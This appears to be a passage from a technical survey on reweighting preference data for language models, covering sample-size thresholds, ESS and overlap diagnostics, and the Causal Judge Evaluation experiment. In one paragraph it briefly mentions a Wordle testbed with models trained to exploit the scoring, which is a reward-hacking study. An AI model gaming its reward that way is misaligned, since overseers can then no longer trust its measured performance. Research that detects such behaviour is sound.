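For the coins, 1 + χ² is 2.8 million. For the exponential example in the previous section, the KL divergence is only 0.9 nats, but χ² is infinite.

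The gap is sometimes narrower. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, studied rare events in systems with little noise. As the events became rarer, the sample sizes based on KL and on the relative standard deviation grew at the same rate.

Suppose the log weights are normally distributed with variance 16. For the weights to average 1, the log weights must have mean −8 under the source, which gives them mean +8 under the target. The KL is 8 nats, so the exp(KL) rule gives about 3,000 draws. But 1 + χ² is e^16, so the population ESS is e^(−16) times the sample size, or one effective draw for every 8.9 million draws.

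Both numbers are correct because they depend on different weights. The average weight depends mainly on log weights around 8, while the average squared weight depends mainly on log weights around 24. The source produces a log weight that large about once in 10^15 draws, so no realistic sample contains one. Such draws contribute to the theoretical variance without affecting the error anyone is likely to see.

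That does not mean 3,000 draws are enough. At exactly exp(KL) draws, t is 0 and the bound on the error is 2.4 times C, which is too large to guarantee anything. Half of the target's probability lies where the weights are above e^8, and a sample of 3,000 has only a 9% chance of including any draw with a weight that large. In a typical sample, the weights average about 0.4, and a single draw accounts for about a third of the total weight.

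Kabluchko (2009), in *Limiting Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Products*, analyzed the behavior at the threshold for weights that are products of many independent factors. The average weight converges to its true mean if the number of draws grows faster than exp(KL), and to half that mean if the number is exactly exp(KL). The central limit theorem has a higher threshold, which for normal log weights with variance 16 is e^32, or about 8 × 10^13 draws.

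Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed the gap that Chatterjee and Diaconis had left around exp(KL). The estimate converges if and only if the weight of a random target example, divided by n, tends to zero. When the log ratio has normal fluctuations, log n must therefore exceed the KL by much more than the size of those fluctuations, which is 4 nats here. The criterion suggests a simple way to judge a planned sample, which is to ask how much of the target has weights larger than n:

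| Number of draws, n | log n | Share of the target with weights above n |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8 | 50% |
| 160,000 | 12 | 16% |
| 8.9 million | 16 | 2.3% |
| 490 million | 20 | 0.1% |

In this example, the number of draws needed for useful accuracy is closer to the chi-squared figure than to exp(KL). For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance bound guarantees a root mean square error of at most 0.1 with about 9 × 10^8 draws, while Chatterjee and Diaconis's bound needs about 2 × 10^13 to guarantee an average error that small. They note that they did not try to make their bounds tight.

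The number of comparisons needed also depends on the loss. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) showed that a sample well below χ² will often fail if the quantity being averaged is the density ratio itself. A preference loss would rarely rise as steeply as the density ratio, because it grows at most in proportion to the gap between two scores.

### Estimating the KL from the weights

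Estimating the KL from the sample and checking whether n exceeds its exponential is uninformative, because every sample passes. With normalized weights v_i, the usual estimate is Σ v_i log(n v_i). *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) notes that this estimate can never exceed log n. In the normal example, a typical sample of 3,000 gives an estimate of about 5 nats when the true value is 8, which would suggest that 150 draws are enough.

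The estimate is more useful as a warning. Phan and colleagues proved that its expected value exceeds the true KL by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats, at any sample size, and their numerical search suggests the real limit is nearer 0.15. So if the estimate averages 12 nats over repeated samples, the true KL is above 11.3. They also proved that if one of n source draws is chosen with probability proportional to its weight, the resulting distribution's KL from the source is at most the estimate's expected value, which is itself at most log n. Reweighting 3,000 comparisons therefore can't move their distribution more than about 8 nats from the source, however far away the target is.

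### Responses and pairs

The log ratio of a text response is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so the KL adds up along the response. It doubles for a pair of independently written responses. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, notes that the variance of a response's weight grows exponentially with the response's length.

Small differences per token are enough to make this a problem. If each token were a choice between two options, with probabilities of 60% and 40% under the target and 50% each under the source, the KL would be 0.02 nats per token. Target probabilities of 66% and 34% would make it about 0.05.

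| KL per token | Tokens per response | exp(KL), one response varies | exp(KL), both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 | 55 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 22,000 | 5 × 10^8 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 22,000 | 5 × 10^8 |

Comparing each new response with a fixed reference answer halves the divergence, which here reduces the comparisons needed from hundreds of millions to tens of thousands. These figures are still optimistic because they are thresholds. For many small, independent shifts, the variance of the log ratio is about twice the KL. The log ratio for the pair at 8 nats then has a variance of 16, as in the normal example, and 9 million comparisons would leave about 2% of the target with weights above n. At 20 nats, the same standard requires about 10^14 comparisons.

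Like the pair weights, the calculation assumes that only the responses differ between source and target. It also assumes exact density ratios. The KL per token must be averaged over text sampled from the target, since the target may produce passages that are very unlikely under the source. The log ratio must also accumulate gradually over the response. If the first sentence determines whether a response is a casual reply or a polished essay, the ratios form separate groups, and the average describes neither group well.

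A developer can lower the KL divergence by basing the weights on a coarser description of the responses, such as their type or length, because discarding detail never increases the divergence. The correction is then valid only if the average loss among responses with the same description is the same in the source and target distributions.

### Weights for tokens and segments

Many training methods avoid the full product. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes using single-token ratios as a standard approximation that keeps the ratios from multiplying. A weight for one token corrects the choice of that token, but the source still generates the text before and after it. A weight for the first 20 tokens corrects the opening, but the source still generates the rest of the response. At 0.02 nats per token, the openings of a pair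 differ by only 0.8 nats, so the weights are stable. But the corrected average describes hybrid responses that neither model would generate alone. Because a preference label applies to the whole response, this change is more serious for preference data than it may look.

Length normalization takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which raises the weight of a T-token response to the power 1/T. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that this is tempering with a power that shrinks as responses get longer, so it pulls long responses further back toward the source. A 200-token response with a log weight of 4 should have a weight of 55, but normalization reduces it to 1.02, which leaves the response almost uncorrected.

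### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection draws N responses from a model, scores them and keeps the best. The target is the distribution of the selected responses, and the source is the model's ordinary output. If there are no ties, a response that scores higher than a share F of ordinary responses has weight N × F^(N−1), which is never more than N. Averaging the squared weights over the source gives E_s[w²] = N²/(2N − 1), so the population ESS is n(2N − 1)/N².

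*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the ESS on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using one logged response for each of 3,973 prompts. The ESS fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256, where the formula gives 31.

Most of the difference arises because Schweisthal and colleagues did not know F and estimated each weight by comparing the logged response with 511 other stored responses to the same prompt. At N = 256, the best of the 512 responses gets a weight of 256, the next about 128 and the third about 64. These estimates are correct on average but more uneven than the exact weights, and without ties they would give an ESS of about 23. Ties probably account for the rest of the difference, because identical responses share the weight of a winner. The results at N = 512 fit this explanation. Without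 ties, only 0.2% of prompts would have a nonzero weight and the ESS would be about 8, but they report 0.5% and about 10.

The KL for best-of-N without ties is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 4.5 nats at N = 256. The threshold, exp(KL), is about 95 draws, and the experiment had 42 times as many. The log ratio is well concentrated and cannot exceed log 256, or 5.5 nats. Even so, the 95% confidence intervals for the weighted estimates of accuracy were 0.63 to 0.74 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding predictions of the reward made the intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times narrower, but their coverage was only 75% to 90%, compared with 92% to 95% for weighting alone. A sample can therefore be far larger than exp(KL) and still be too small to show whether selection helped.

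## Why can weights look healthy when the data miss the target?

The ESS, k-hat and the estimated KL divergence all use the weights of source examples. No weight exists for a kind of text absent from the source sample, so a large part of the target can be missing without affecting these statistics.

### A target that is half missing

Suppose every source response is a story, while the target is half stories and half poems. Suppose also that the distribution of stories is the same in both. Every story then has a density ratio of 0.5/1 = 0.5, so all 1,000 responses in a source sample of that size have equal weights.

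Because the weights are equal, the ESS is 1,000 out of 1,000, the largest weight is 0.1% of the total, and the weights have no upper tail. The KL estimate is 0 nats, although the true divergence is infinite. If the average loss is 0.2 on stories and 0.6 on poems, the true target average is 0.4, but the self-normalized estimate is 0.2, the same as without weights. With a standard deviation of 0.1 among the stories' losses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.194 to 0.206, and collecting more stories only narrows it around the wrong value.

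The ESS is also 100% if the source writes poems so rarely that the sample contains none. At a rate of one poem per billion responses, the population ESS is only about four billionths of the sample size.

### The average weight

The raw weights do contain one warning. Averaging the density ratio over the source adds up the target's probability wherever the source has any:

E_s[w] = Σ p_s(z) × p_t(z)/p_s(z) = P_t(support of the source).

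The average weight before normalization equals 1 if the source supports the whole target. In the example it equals 0.5, because half the target is missing. Self-normalization divides every weight by 0.5, which makes them all 1 and hides the missing half, so an analyst has to record the average before normalizing. The unnormalized estimate of the loss is 0.1, which is even further from the true loss of 0.4 because it counts the loss on poems as zero.

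If poems are very rare in the source rather than absent, the weights have a population mean of 1, but they still average 0.5 in almost every sample. A low average can also come from a heavy tail, as with the normally distributed log weights in the previous section. The check doesn't distinguish the two causes, but the correction is unreliable either way.

An average weight close to 1 is weak evidence that the data cover the target. With 1,000 weights that have a standard deviation of 1.3, the average has a standard error of 0.04. Missing 5% of the target would lower the expected average to only 0.95, which is hard to distinguish from sampling noise, yet the loss on that 5% could be very high. Errors in the estimated density ratio can also push the average back toward 1 and hide a missing region.

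The check also requires ratios on their true scale, which exact language-model probabilities or a well-calibrated classifier provide. For example, if a classifier's data contain 1,000 source stories and 1,000 target responses, 500 of which are stories, then a third of the pooled stories come from the target. A story's odds of being from the target are therefore 1/2, and its weight is 0.5. The check is useless if the method forces the weights to average 1.

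### An experiment with five policies

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether they could estimate the average quality of one language model's responses by reweighting responses from another. They scored single responses instead of comparing pairs, so each weight is the ratio for one response.

They started with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and kept the 4,961 for which they could obtain usable likelihoods. The source policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, the instruction a model receives before the conversation. They compared it with four target policies:

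- an identical copy, with the same model and system prompt but a different random seed;
- the same model with a changed system prompt, which told it to imagine parallel universes and choose the response that would most improve the user's life;
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B;
- a deliberately unhelpful version, with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score every response from 0 to 100, rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and treated them as the truth. GPT-4.1 nano, which is about 16 times cheaper, also scored every response. To calibrate GPT-4.1 nano's scores, they fitted a curve that predicted GPT-5's score from them, using between 5% and 100% of the GPT-5 scores.

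The study compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes and five labeling rates, with 50 random seeds each, for 16,250 runs. The direct method generates a new response from the target policy for each prompt and averages the calibrated scores. The weighting methods use only the source responses. Doubly robust methods combine predictions with weights.

The best direct method, which included response length in the calibration, ordered 94% of policy pairs correctly. Self-normalized weighting ordered 38% correctly and weighting with stabilized weights ordered 47%, while guessing would give 50%. The stabilized weights identified the best of the five policies 19% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

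| Target policy | Raw ESS | Stabilized ESS | Raw tail index | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 1.08 | 79.6% |
| Changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.56 | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.32 | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful version | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.13 | 25.6% |

The tail index is 1/k, so lower values mean heavier tails. Stabilization raised it above 10 for every policy. Target-typicality coverage (TTC) is the share of source responses whose wording is about as predictable to the target policy as its own usual output.

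The raw weights showed clear signs of a problem. For the changed system prompt, the ESS was 0.6%, or about 30 responses, and the tail index corresponded to a k of 1.8, far above any acceptable value. These numbers became misleading only after stabilization. The experiment is therefore better evidence that stabilization can hide a problem than that raw weights fail to reveal one.

The raw ESS was also informative in a smaller test. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes weighting recorded Wordle games played by models. For a harmless change in behavior, the weighted estimate was 0.397, compared with 0.385 to 0.401 in actual play. The ESS was 0.00 for models trained to exploit the scoring, and only 0.03 for even the best honest improvement.

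Landesberg and Narayan's confidence intervals were also more informative than the stabilized ESS. With stabilized weights, the 95% intervals covered the true value 99% of the time, but they scored about ten times worse than the direct method's intervals on a measure that penalizes width. This supports Dutta and colleagues' case for reporting intervals.

The ranking results come from one set of prompts and one source policy, with no human judgments. *CJE*, a later description of the accompanying software, calls the experiment a "model-reference study, not human validation." GPT-5 also scored each response only once, at a setting that makes its scores partly random.

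### What stabilization did

The stabilization procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the raw weights by their average, so that they average 1 however much of the target is missing.
2. Fit one set of weights that can only rise with the cheap judge's score and another that can only fall with it.
3. Mix these two sets with a third in which every weight is 1, choosing the proportions that make the product of weight and score vary least.
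4. If the variance of the weights is still above 1, pull them toward 1 until it is not.

The constant weights and the final limit are optional. When an analyst applies the limit at its default of 1, the ESS cannot fall below 50% of the sample size, because it equals the sample size divided by (1 + variance). The third step also favors nearly equal weights, since they add little variance. A high ESS after this procedure is therefore weak evidence that the weighted data match the target.

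When the weights average 1, the weighted average score equals the source average plus the covariance between weight and score. That covariance cannot exceed, in magnitude, the product of their standard deviations. An ESS of 95.4% means the weights have a standard deviation of 0.22. If the calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, weighting can move the estimate by at most 0.022, even if the target policy's true average score is much further from the source average.

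This would explain why stabilization reduced the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025, close to the direct method's 0.022 to 0.026, while the rankings remained close to random. The error figures exclude the unhelpful policy, and the other policies seem to have had similar true scores of roughly 0.75. An estimator that returned the source average for every policy would have a small error on them but give no information about their order. The experiment did not test this directly, because none of the 13 estimators was the plain source average.

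The raw weights probably did worse than guessing for a different reason. Each token's log ratio is negative on average for source text, so long responses tend to get tiny weights and a few short ones determine the estimate. The larger model's weights spanned 130 orders of magnitude.

### A lower bound on the standard error

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to a source policy that rarely produces text typical of the target. They support this with a lower bound on the standard error of a weighted average. For any set T of prompt-response pairs, let α be its probability under the target and β its probability under the source. The score Y can vary when the same response is scored repeatedly, and σ² is the smallest such variance in T. The bound follows in four steps.

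1. The variance of w × Y is at least the part due to noise in the scores, which is E_s[w² × Var(Y | prompt, response)].
2. Counting only the examples in T, and using the smallest noise there, reduces this to σ² × E_s[w² inside T].
3. Within T, the source average of w is α/β, and the average of w² is (α/β)² × (1 + χ²_T). Here χ²_T is the chi-squared divergence between target and source when both are restricted to T. Since T has probability β, E_s[w² inside T] = (α²/β) × (1 + χ²_T).
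4. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

standard error ≥ σ × α/√(βn) × √(1 + χ²_T).

A sample contains about βn examples from T, and unequal weights reduce their ESS to βn/(1 + χ²_T). The bound is σα divided by the square root of this ESS. Suppose T makes up 90% of the target (α = 0.9) but only 50 of 5,000 source examples (β = 0.01). If the noise level σ is 0.2, the standard error is at least 0.025, even when those 50 examples have equal weights.

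TTC estimates β for one particular choice of T:

1. For each response, average the negative log probability of its tokens under the target policy. This average is called surprisal, and it is low for predictable text.
2. Find the surprisal below which 90% of the target policy's own responses fall. T contains everything below that cutoff, so α is 0.9.
3. Calculate the share of source responses below the cutoff. That share is the TTC.

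Landesberg and Narayan advise against weighting when TTC is below 0.70, a threshold they chose for about 5,000 examples and a smallest detectable difference of 0.02 between policies. Detecting such a difference 80% of the time requires a standard error of about 0.005 for each policy. With a TTC of 0.70, the bound is that low only if σ√(1 + χ²_T) is about 0.33. The threshold therefore needs recalculating for data with a different size or noise level.

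The bound also changes gradually around a TTC of 70%. It varies with 1/√TTC, so lowering TTC from 70% to 49%, the value for the changed system prompt, raises the bound by only 19% if everything else stays the same.

### Does the bound explain the failure?

Under the formula, low TTC appears to account for only a small part of the inflation in standard errors. Landesberg and Narayan report that the standard errors for the three changed policies are inflated by factors of 24 to 61. For the larger model, which has a TTC of 19%, α/√β is 2.1. If the reported factor of 24 is 2.1 times √(1 + χ²_T), unequal weights inside T contribute a factor of about 12. On the same assumption, they contribute a factor of about 47 for the changed system prompt, which has the highest TTC of the three policies but also the largest total inflation.

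The bound applies to exact density ratios, not stabilized weights. If every weight is 1, the standard error is the scores' standard deviation divided by √n, however small β is. Stabilization can therefore reduce the standard error below the bound while biasing the estimate. In the example with stories and poems, if T is the poems, the bound is infinite, but the estimate has a tiny standard error and is wrong by 0.2.

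The noise term also limits how useful the bound is. The weighting methods averaged calibrated scores from the cheap judge, which ran at temperature 0 and so would score the same response almost identically each time. This makes σ, and therefore the bound, close to zero. The bound is more relevant to human preference labels, which are noisier. But σ² is the smallest noise in T, so it can also be near zero if people agree almost perfectly on some of the pairs.

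Landesberg and Narayan's simulation is better evidence that weighting can fail even when the likelihoods are exact. They generated sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and computed the weights exactly. For medium and large differences between source and target, TTC fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, and the weighting error grew from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the direct method's error stayed near 0.01. For the smallest difference, TTC remained above 70% beyond 100 tokens.

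The score in this simulation depended only on the first token, plus noise. Since the tokens were independent, weighting by the first token's ratio alone would have been valid at every length. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the problems with weighting whole sequences than of a lack of useful data in the source.

### The identical copy

The identical copy tests the weights themselves. Because both policies use the same model and system prompt, every true density ratio is 1 and the ESS should be 100%. The computed ESS was 26.2%, so the likelihoods contained substantial errors.

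Landesberg and Narayan obtained the likelihoods by feeding each response back through the model and recording each token's probability. They suggest that differences in how the service split text into tokens, randomness in the service and rounding errors could have distorted the results. Their procedure requires repeated calls to agree within 10^(−7), but a service that met this requirement would have given the identical copy an ESS of almost exactly 100%.

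Small errors can do this damage. If the errors in the log weights were normally distributed, an ESS of 26% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats per response. Independent errors of roughly 7% per token would add up to that over 300 tokens. If each comparison had two responses with independent errors, the ESS would fall to 7% without any change in the policy.

The TTC of the copy was also wrong. By definition, 90% of responses from an identical policy should fall below the cutoff, but only 79.6% did. With 4,961 responses, sampling error would explain at most a percentage point or two of that gap. This makes the TTC values for the other policies less certain too.

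The likelihoods still contained some information, since the copy had a far higher ESS than the changed policies. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of faulty likelihoods from the effects of poor overlap. Stabilization raised the copy's ESS to 99%, which hid the fault.

Temperature could have caused another error. The policies generated responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and the density ratio must use these altered probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan say that their likelihoods match the sampling distribution because they did not use top-p or top-k sampling, but this is true only if the service applied the 0.7 temperature when calculating the likelihoods. The test with the identical copy would not detect a mismatch, because the error would cancel out in the ratio.

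### What TTC can miss

TTC measures how much of the source looks typical of the target, while coverage is the share of target examples that resemble something in the source. TTC can be high even when coverage is low. In the example with stories and poems, if both kinds of text have the same distribution of surprisal, TTC is 90%, the same as for a perfect match, even though half the target is missing from the source.

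Averaging over tokens also lets predictable text pass even when the target policy would rarely write it. Suppose a refusal begins with a token that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the target, and each of the next 99 tokens has a surprisal of 0.1 nats. The refusal's average surprisal is only 0.19 nats per token. A source full of such refusals could have a high TTC even if the target mostly writes detailed answers.

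A low TTC doesn't always rule out weighting, either. Suppose 30% of the source matches the target exactly and the rest is irrelevant text with high surprisal. TTC is 27%, well below the threshold. But a set of 5,000 source examples would still contain 1,500 useful ones with equal weights, which may be enough.

TTC also requires token probabilities under the target policy. A developer can compute it when the source is human writing and the target is a language model, but not when the roles are reversed, because human writing has no known token probabilities. For preference pairs, a developer would also have to check that both responses are typical of the target. If each response's typicality were independent of the other's, the TTC of 49.4% for the changed system prompt would fall to 24% for pairs.

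The overlap gates in *Causal Judge Evaluation* include another comparison that uses target responses. It divides the cheap judge's scores into bins and sums √(p_s × p_t) over the bins, where p_s and p_t are the shares of source and target scores in each bin. The result is 1 if the score distributions are identical, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend at least 0.85. But stories and poems can receive the same scores, so this check can also miss a gap in the text.

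### Checking against target labels

A more direct check is to label some target responses. Landesberg and Narayan propose a residual audit, which compares the reference scores Y with the calibrated predictions f on a random sample of responses from the target policy. The identity

E_t[Y] − E_t[f] = E_t[Y − f]

means that the average residual equals the error in the predicted average score. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy and a t-test of whether the average residual is zero. If the test fails, one should recalibrate with target labels or refuse to report an absolute score.

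The identical copy, the changed system prompt and the larger model passed the audit. The unhelpful policy failed, and GPT-5's scores for it averaged 0.31 below the calibrated predictions. In a separate experiment on programming problems, where unit tests provided the correct answers, the audit showed that GPT-4o mini overestimated the success rate of its own programs by 0.065 after calibration on another model's programs.

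This audit tests the direct method's predictions, not the importance weights. A developer can test reweighted preference data in a similar way, by comparing the weighted estimate of accuracy with accuracy on newly labeled target pairs. Unlike the ESS, this comparison covers kinds of text missing from the source, provided they appear in the new sample.

The software for *Causal Judge Evaluation* has moved away from weighting. Its package description for release 0.2.25 recommended weighting only when overlap diagnostics "look healthy enough to trust reweighting." By release 0.11.0, according to *CJE*, users who wanted to reweight logged responses had to use a frozen older version.

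An audit can pass despite errors that cancel out, such as stories scored too high and poems scored too low. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the residuals within each tenth of the score range. A small audit can also miss an average error. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 0.08, and a test with 200 labels has the same chance of detecting one of about 0.04. The newer software can classify an audit as inconclusive instead of passing every audit that finds no error.

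## How do causal inference researchers diagnose and handle poor overlap?

Medical researchers often have to compare treatments without a randomized trial, so they need to know whether patients who received one treatment can stand in for patients who received another. Developers who reuse preference data similarly need to know whether old comparisons can stand in for new ones. Most of the researchers' methods apply to preference data if we read "treated" as "from the target sample".

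### The propensity score

Natalizumab and fingolimod are drugs for multiple sclerosis. Suppose doctors give natalizumab to 80% of patients with frequent relapses and to 20% of patients with mild disease, and fingolimod to the rest. Directly comparing their patients' outcomes would make natalizumab look worse than it is, because its patients were sicker to begin with.

The propensity score, e(x), is the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment. Here the treatment is natalizumab, and the score is 0.8 for patients with frequent relapses and 0.2 for mild cases. Inverse probability weighting gives each treated patient a weight of 1/e(x) and each untreated patient a weight of 1/(1 − e(x)). With 100 patients of each kind, the 20 mild cases on natalizumab count as five each and the 80 patients with frequent relapses count as 1.25 each, so each kind adds up to 100.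 The weighted fingolimod patients also add up to 100 of each kind, which makes the two groups comparable.

This works only if e lies strictly between 0 and 1. Some patients started natalizumab before fingolimod was on the market, so they had no chance of receiving fingolimod. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares the two drugs with and without these patients. With weighting, including them hardly changed the result for relapses but substantially lowered the estimated difference in worsening disability, although the confidence intervals overlapped. With matching, which pairs each patient with a similar one on the other drug, including them substantially inflated the estimates for relapses. The effect of missing overlap therefore depends on the outcome and the method, so finding little change in one result is weak evidence that the others are reliable.

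### Overlap in one direction

In reweighting, e is the classifier probability from the first section. If the source and target samples are the same size, a source example has a weight of e/(1 − e).

This weight grows without limit as e approaches 1 but shrinks to zero as e approaches 0, so source data that is rare in the target does no harm. Estimating an average treatment effect for all patients requires overlap at both extremes of e, because each group is used to estimate the other's counterfactual outcomes.

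D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) state the overlap requirement formally in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. A well-behaved estimate of the average effect requires η ≤ e ≤ 1 − η for some positive η, a condition called strict overlap. Estimating the effect on treated patients alone, which is the case that matches reweighting, requires only e ≤ 1 − η. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this one-sided condition as a lower limit on e in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, but this appears to be a slip, since their formula for the effect on the treated divides by 1 − e.

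### Checking for overlap

Many medical studies skip these checks. Of the 79 studies covered by *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported checking it.

Zhou, Matsouaka and Thomas (2020), in *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification*, describe two routine checks. One compares histograms of the propensity score in the two groups. In the example with four kinds of response and equal sample sizes, casual replies have a score of 0.17, plain explanations 0.33, polished essays 0.96 and outlines 1. About 72% of the target has a score above 0.9, compared with 2% of the source, so the poor overlap is easy to see in the histograms.

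They do so only because this classifier can distinguish the four kinds. If its only input were the number of spelling mistakes, the histograms might overlap almost completely. An overfitted classifier can cause the opposite error by separating samples that come from the same distribution.

A classifier can also be slightly wrong in a way that histograms don't reveal. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a survey in which half the people did not respond. The true mean was 210, but the mean among respondents was 200. The analyst's model of who responds used distorted versions of the right variables. On the log-odds scale, its fitted scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct model's. Respondents' and nonrespondents' scores overlapped well, and a standard test in one sample found nothing wrong.

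With 1,000 people per sample, weighting had a root mean square error of 1.8 under the correct model and 12.1 under the wrong one. Ignoring the nonresponse would have given an error of about 10. The median error under the wrong model was 2.8, so a minority of samples with enormous weights caused most of the root mean square error. Under the wrong model, that error rose from 8.4 with 200 people per sample to 12.1 with 1,000.

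Extreme weights are a warning sign of poor overlap, but overlap can be poor even when the weights are moderate. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou, 2022) repeats this point from a 2012 paper by Petersen and colleagues. The missing poems in the previous section are an example.

The second routine check is covariate balance, which asks whether the weighted source resembles the target on measured features. The usual statistic is the standardized mean difference,

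d = (target mean − weighted source mean) / standard deviation,

and a common convention accepts values between −0.1 and 0.1. Unlike the ESS, this statistic uses the target sample, so it can reveal a missing kind of response. For the share of outlines, with the standard deviation pooled over the two groups, d is about 0.7 whatever the weights.

The analyst must have recorded whether a response is an outline, though. The source and target can also have equal means without overlapping at all. If every source response has 300 words and the target is half 100-word and half 500-word responses, d for length is 0. Comparing the whole distribution of each feature would catch this case, but not a missing combination of features, such as long jokes.

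Another check is whether each target example lies in the convex hull of the source, meaning that its features are a weighted average of those of source examples. If it does, any estimate for it is an interpolation. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) attributes the check to King and Zeng and notes that data with even a moderate number of features rarely pass. A target example can also pass when no source example is close to it. For example, a 300-word response lies in the hull of 100-word and 500-word responses even if the source has nothing in between.

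Petersen and colleagues proposed measuring the damage by simulation. Applied to preference data, their method has four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the loss from the features, and another that predicts whether an example comes from the source or the target.
2. Generate many artificial data sets from the two models.
3. Apply the planned weighting to each one.
4. Compare the average estimate with the true target average, which is known because the loss model generated the data.

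The gap estimates the bias caused by thin overlap. It is more informative than a histogram because it is in the units of the final answer and accounts for clipping or any other modification. But the simulation treats the fitted models as true, so it cannot reveal errors in them. It also requires an assumed loss for responses without labels. If the loss model gave the outlines the same average loss as the rest of the target, the simulation would show no bias in the self-normalized estimate, whatever the real loss on outlines was. An analyst can at least repeat the simulation with several assumed losses and see how much the answer changes.

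### Overlap with many features

Adding features makes it more plausible that examples with the same features would receive the same judgments, but it also makes the two groups easier to tell apart. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents this as a tension between the two main assumptions of causal inference, and D'Amour and colleagues showed how severe the tension becomes.

To see their argument for overlap in one direction, suppose the samples are equal in size and e never exceeds 0.9, so no density ratio exceeds 9.

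1. Since the weights average 1, E_s[w²] is at most 9 × E_s[w] = 9, and their variance is at most 8.
2. The difference between a feature's target mean and its source mean is the covariance of the feature with the weight.
3. Take p uncorrelated features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 in the source. Their squared covariances with the weight cannot add up to more than the variance of the weight.
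4. The average difference in means is therefore at most √(8/p) standard deviations.

This limit is 0.89 for 10 features, 0.28 for 100 and 0.09 for 1,000. With enough unrelated features, the source and target must be nearly identical on most of them before any weighting.

The KL divergence has a similar limit. If no density ratio exceeds 9, the divergence over a whole response is at most log 9, or 2.2 nats, regardless of length. At 0.02 nats per token, a response reaches this limit after 110 tokens. Classifier accuracy is a quick test of the same condition. D'Amour and colleagues proved that strict overlap with η = 0.1 limits any classifier to 90% accuracy. If overlap holds in only one direction, the limit is about 94% for samples of equal size, because the source may contain material that is easy to recognize. Higher accuracy on new examples means some density ratios exceed 9.

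The restriction is weaker if the features are strongly correlated or if the shift depends on only a few of them. D'Amour and colleagues note that overlap in a summary of the features is enough if the summary contains everything relevant to which group an example belongs to. For example, if a shift changed only the length of responses, also recording their tone would not make the shift harder to correct. For preference data, an analyst can also leave out features that distinguish the sources but don't affect judgments, such as the type of quotation mark.

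### What each remedy estimates

Zhou and colleagues express most of the common remedies with one formula. Let f(x) be the distribution of the pooled sample, and let h(x) be a function the analyst chooses to set how much each kind of example counts. Source examples have a distribution proportional to f × (1 − e), so weighting them by h/(1 − e) makes it proportional to f × h. Each choice of h therefore describes a particular population, even when the analyst chose h only to control the variance.

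The table applies this to the four kinds of response, with equal samples and self-normalized estimates. It lists the shares of casual replies, plain explanations and polished essays after weighting. In the full target, these shares are 14%, 14% and 52%, outlines make up the other 20%, and the true loss is 0.35.

| Method | h | Weight on a source example | Shares after weighting | ESS per 1,000 | Estimated loss |
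|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 − e | 1 | 70%, 28%, 2% | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| Density ratio | e | w = e/(1 − e) | 17.5%, 17.5%, 65% | 47 | 0.31 |
| Clipping at 10 | smaller of e and 10(1 − e) | smaller of w and 10 | 29%, 29%, 42% | 110 | 0.25 |
| Trimming outside 0.1 to 0.9 | e inside, 0 outside | w inside, 0 outside | 50%, 50%, 0% | 800 | 0.15 |
| Overlap weights | e(1 − e) | e | 51%, 41%, 8% | 761 | 0.17 |
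| Matching weights | smaller of e and 1 − e | smaller of w and 1 | 47%, 47%, 7% | 763 | 0.17 |
| Entropy weights | −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e) | h/(1 − e) | 52%, 37%, 12% | 648 | 0.17 |

The methods with a high ESS all give estimates close to the unweighted one. Their estimates are stable because they apply to a population that resembles the source. The table also shows that matching weights, which have their own literature in medicine, are equivalent to clipping the density ratio at 1.

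The table omits stabilized weights because they describe the same population as ordinary weights. In medicine, stabilizing usually means multiplying each group's weights by that group's share of the sample. This factor is constant within a group, so it cancels in a self-normalized estimate and leaves the group's ESS unchanged. *Causal Judge Evaluation* used a different and much stronger stabilization procedure that reshaped the weights.

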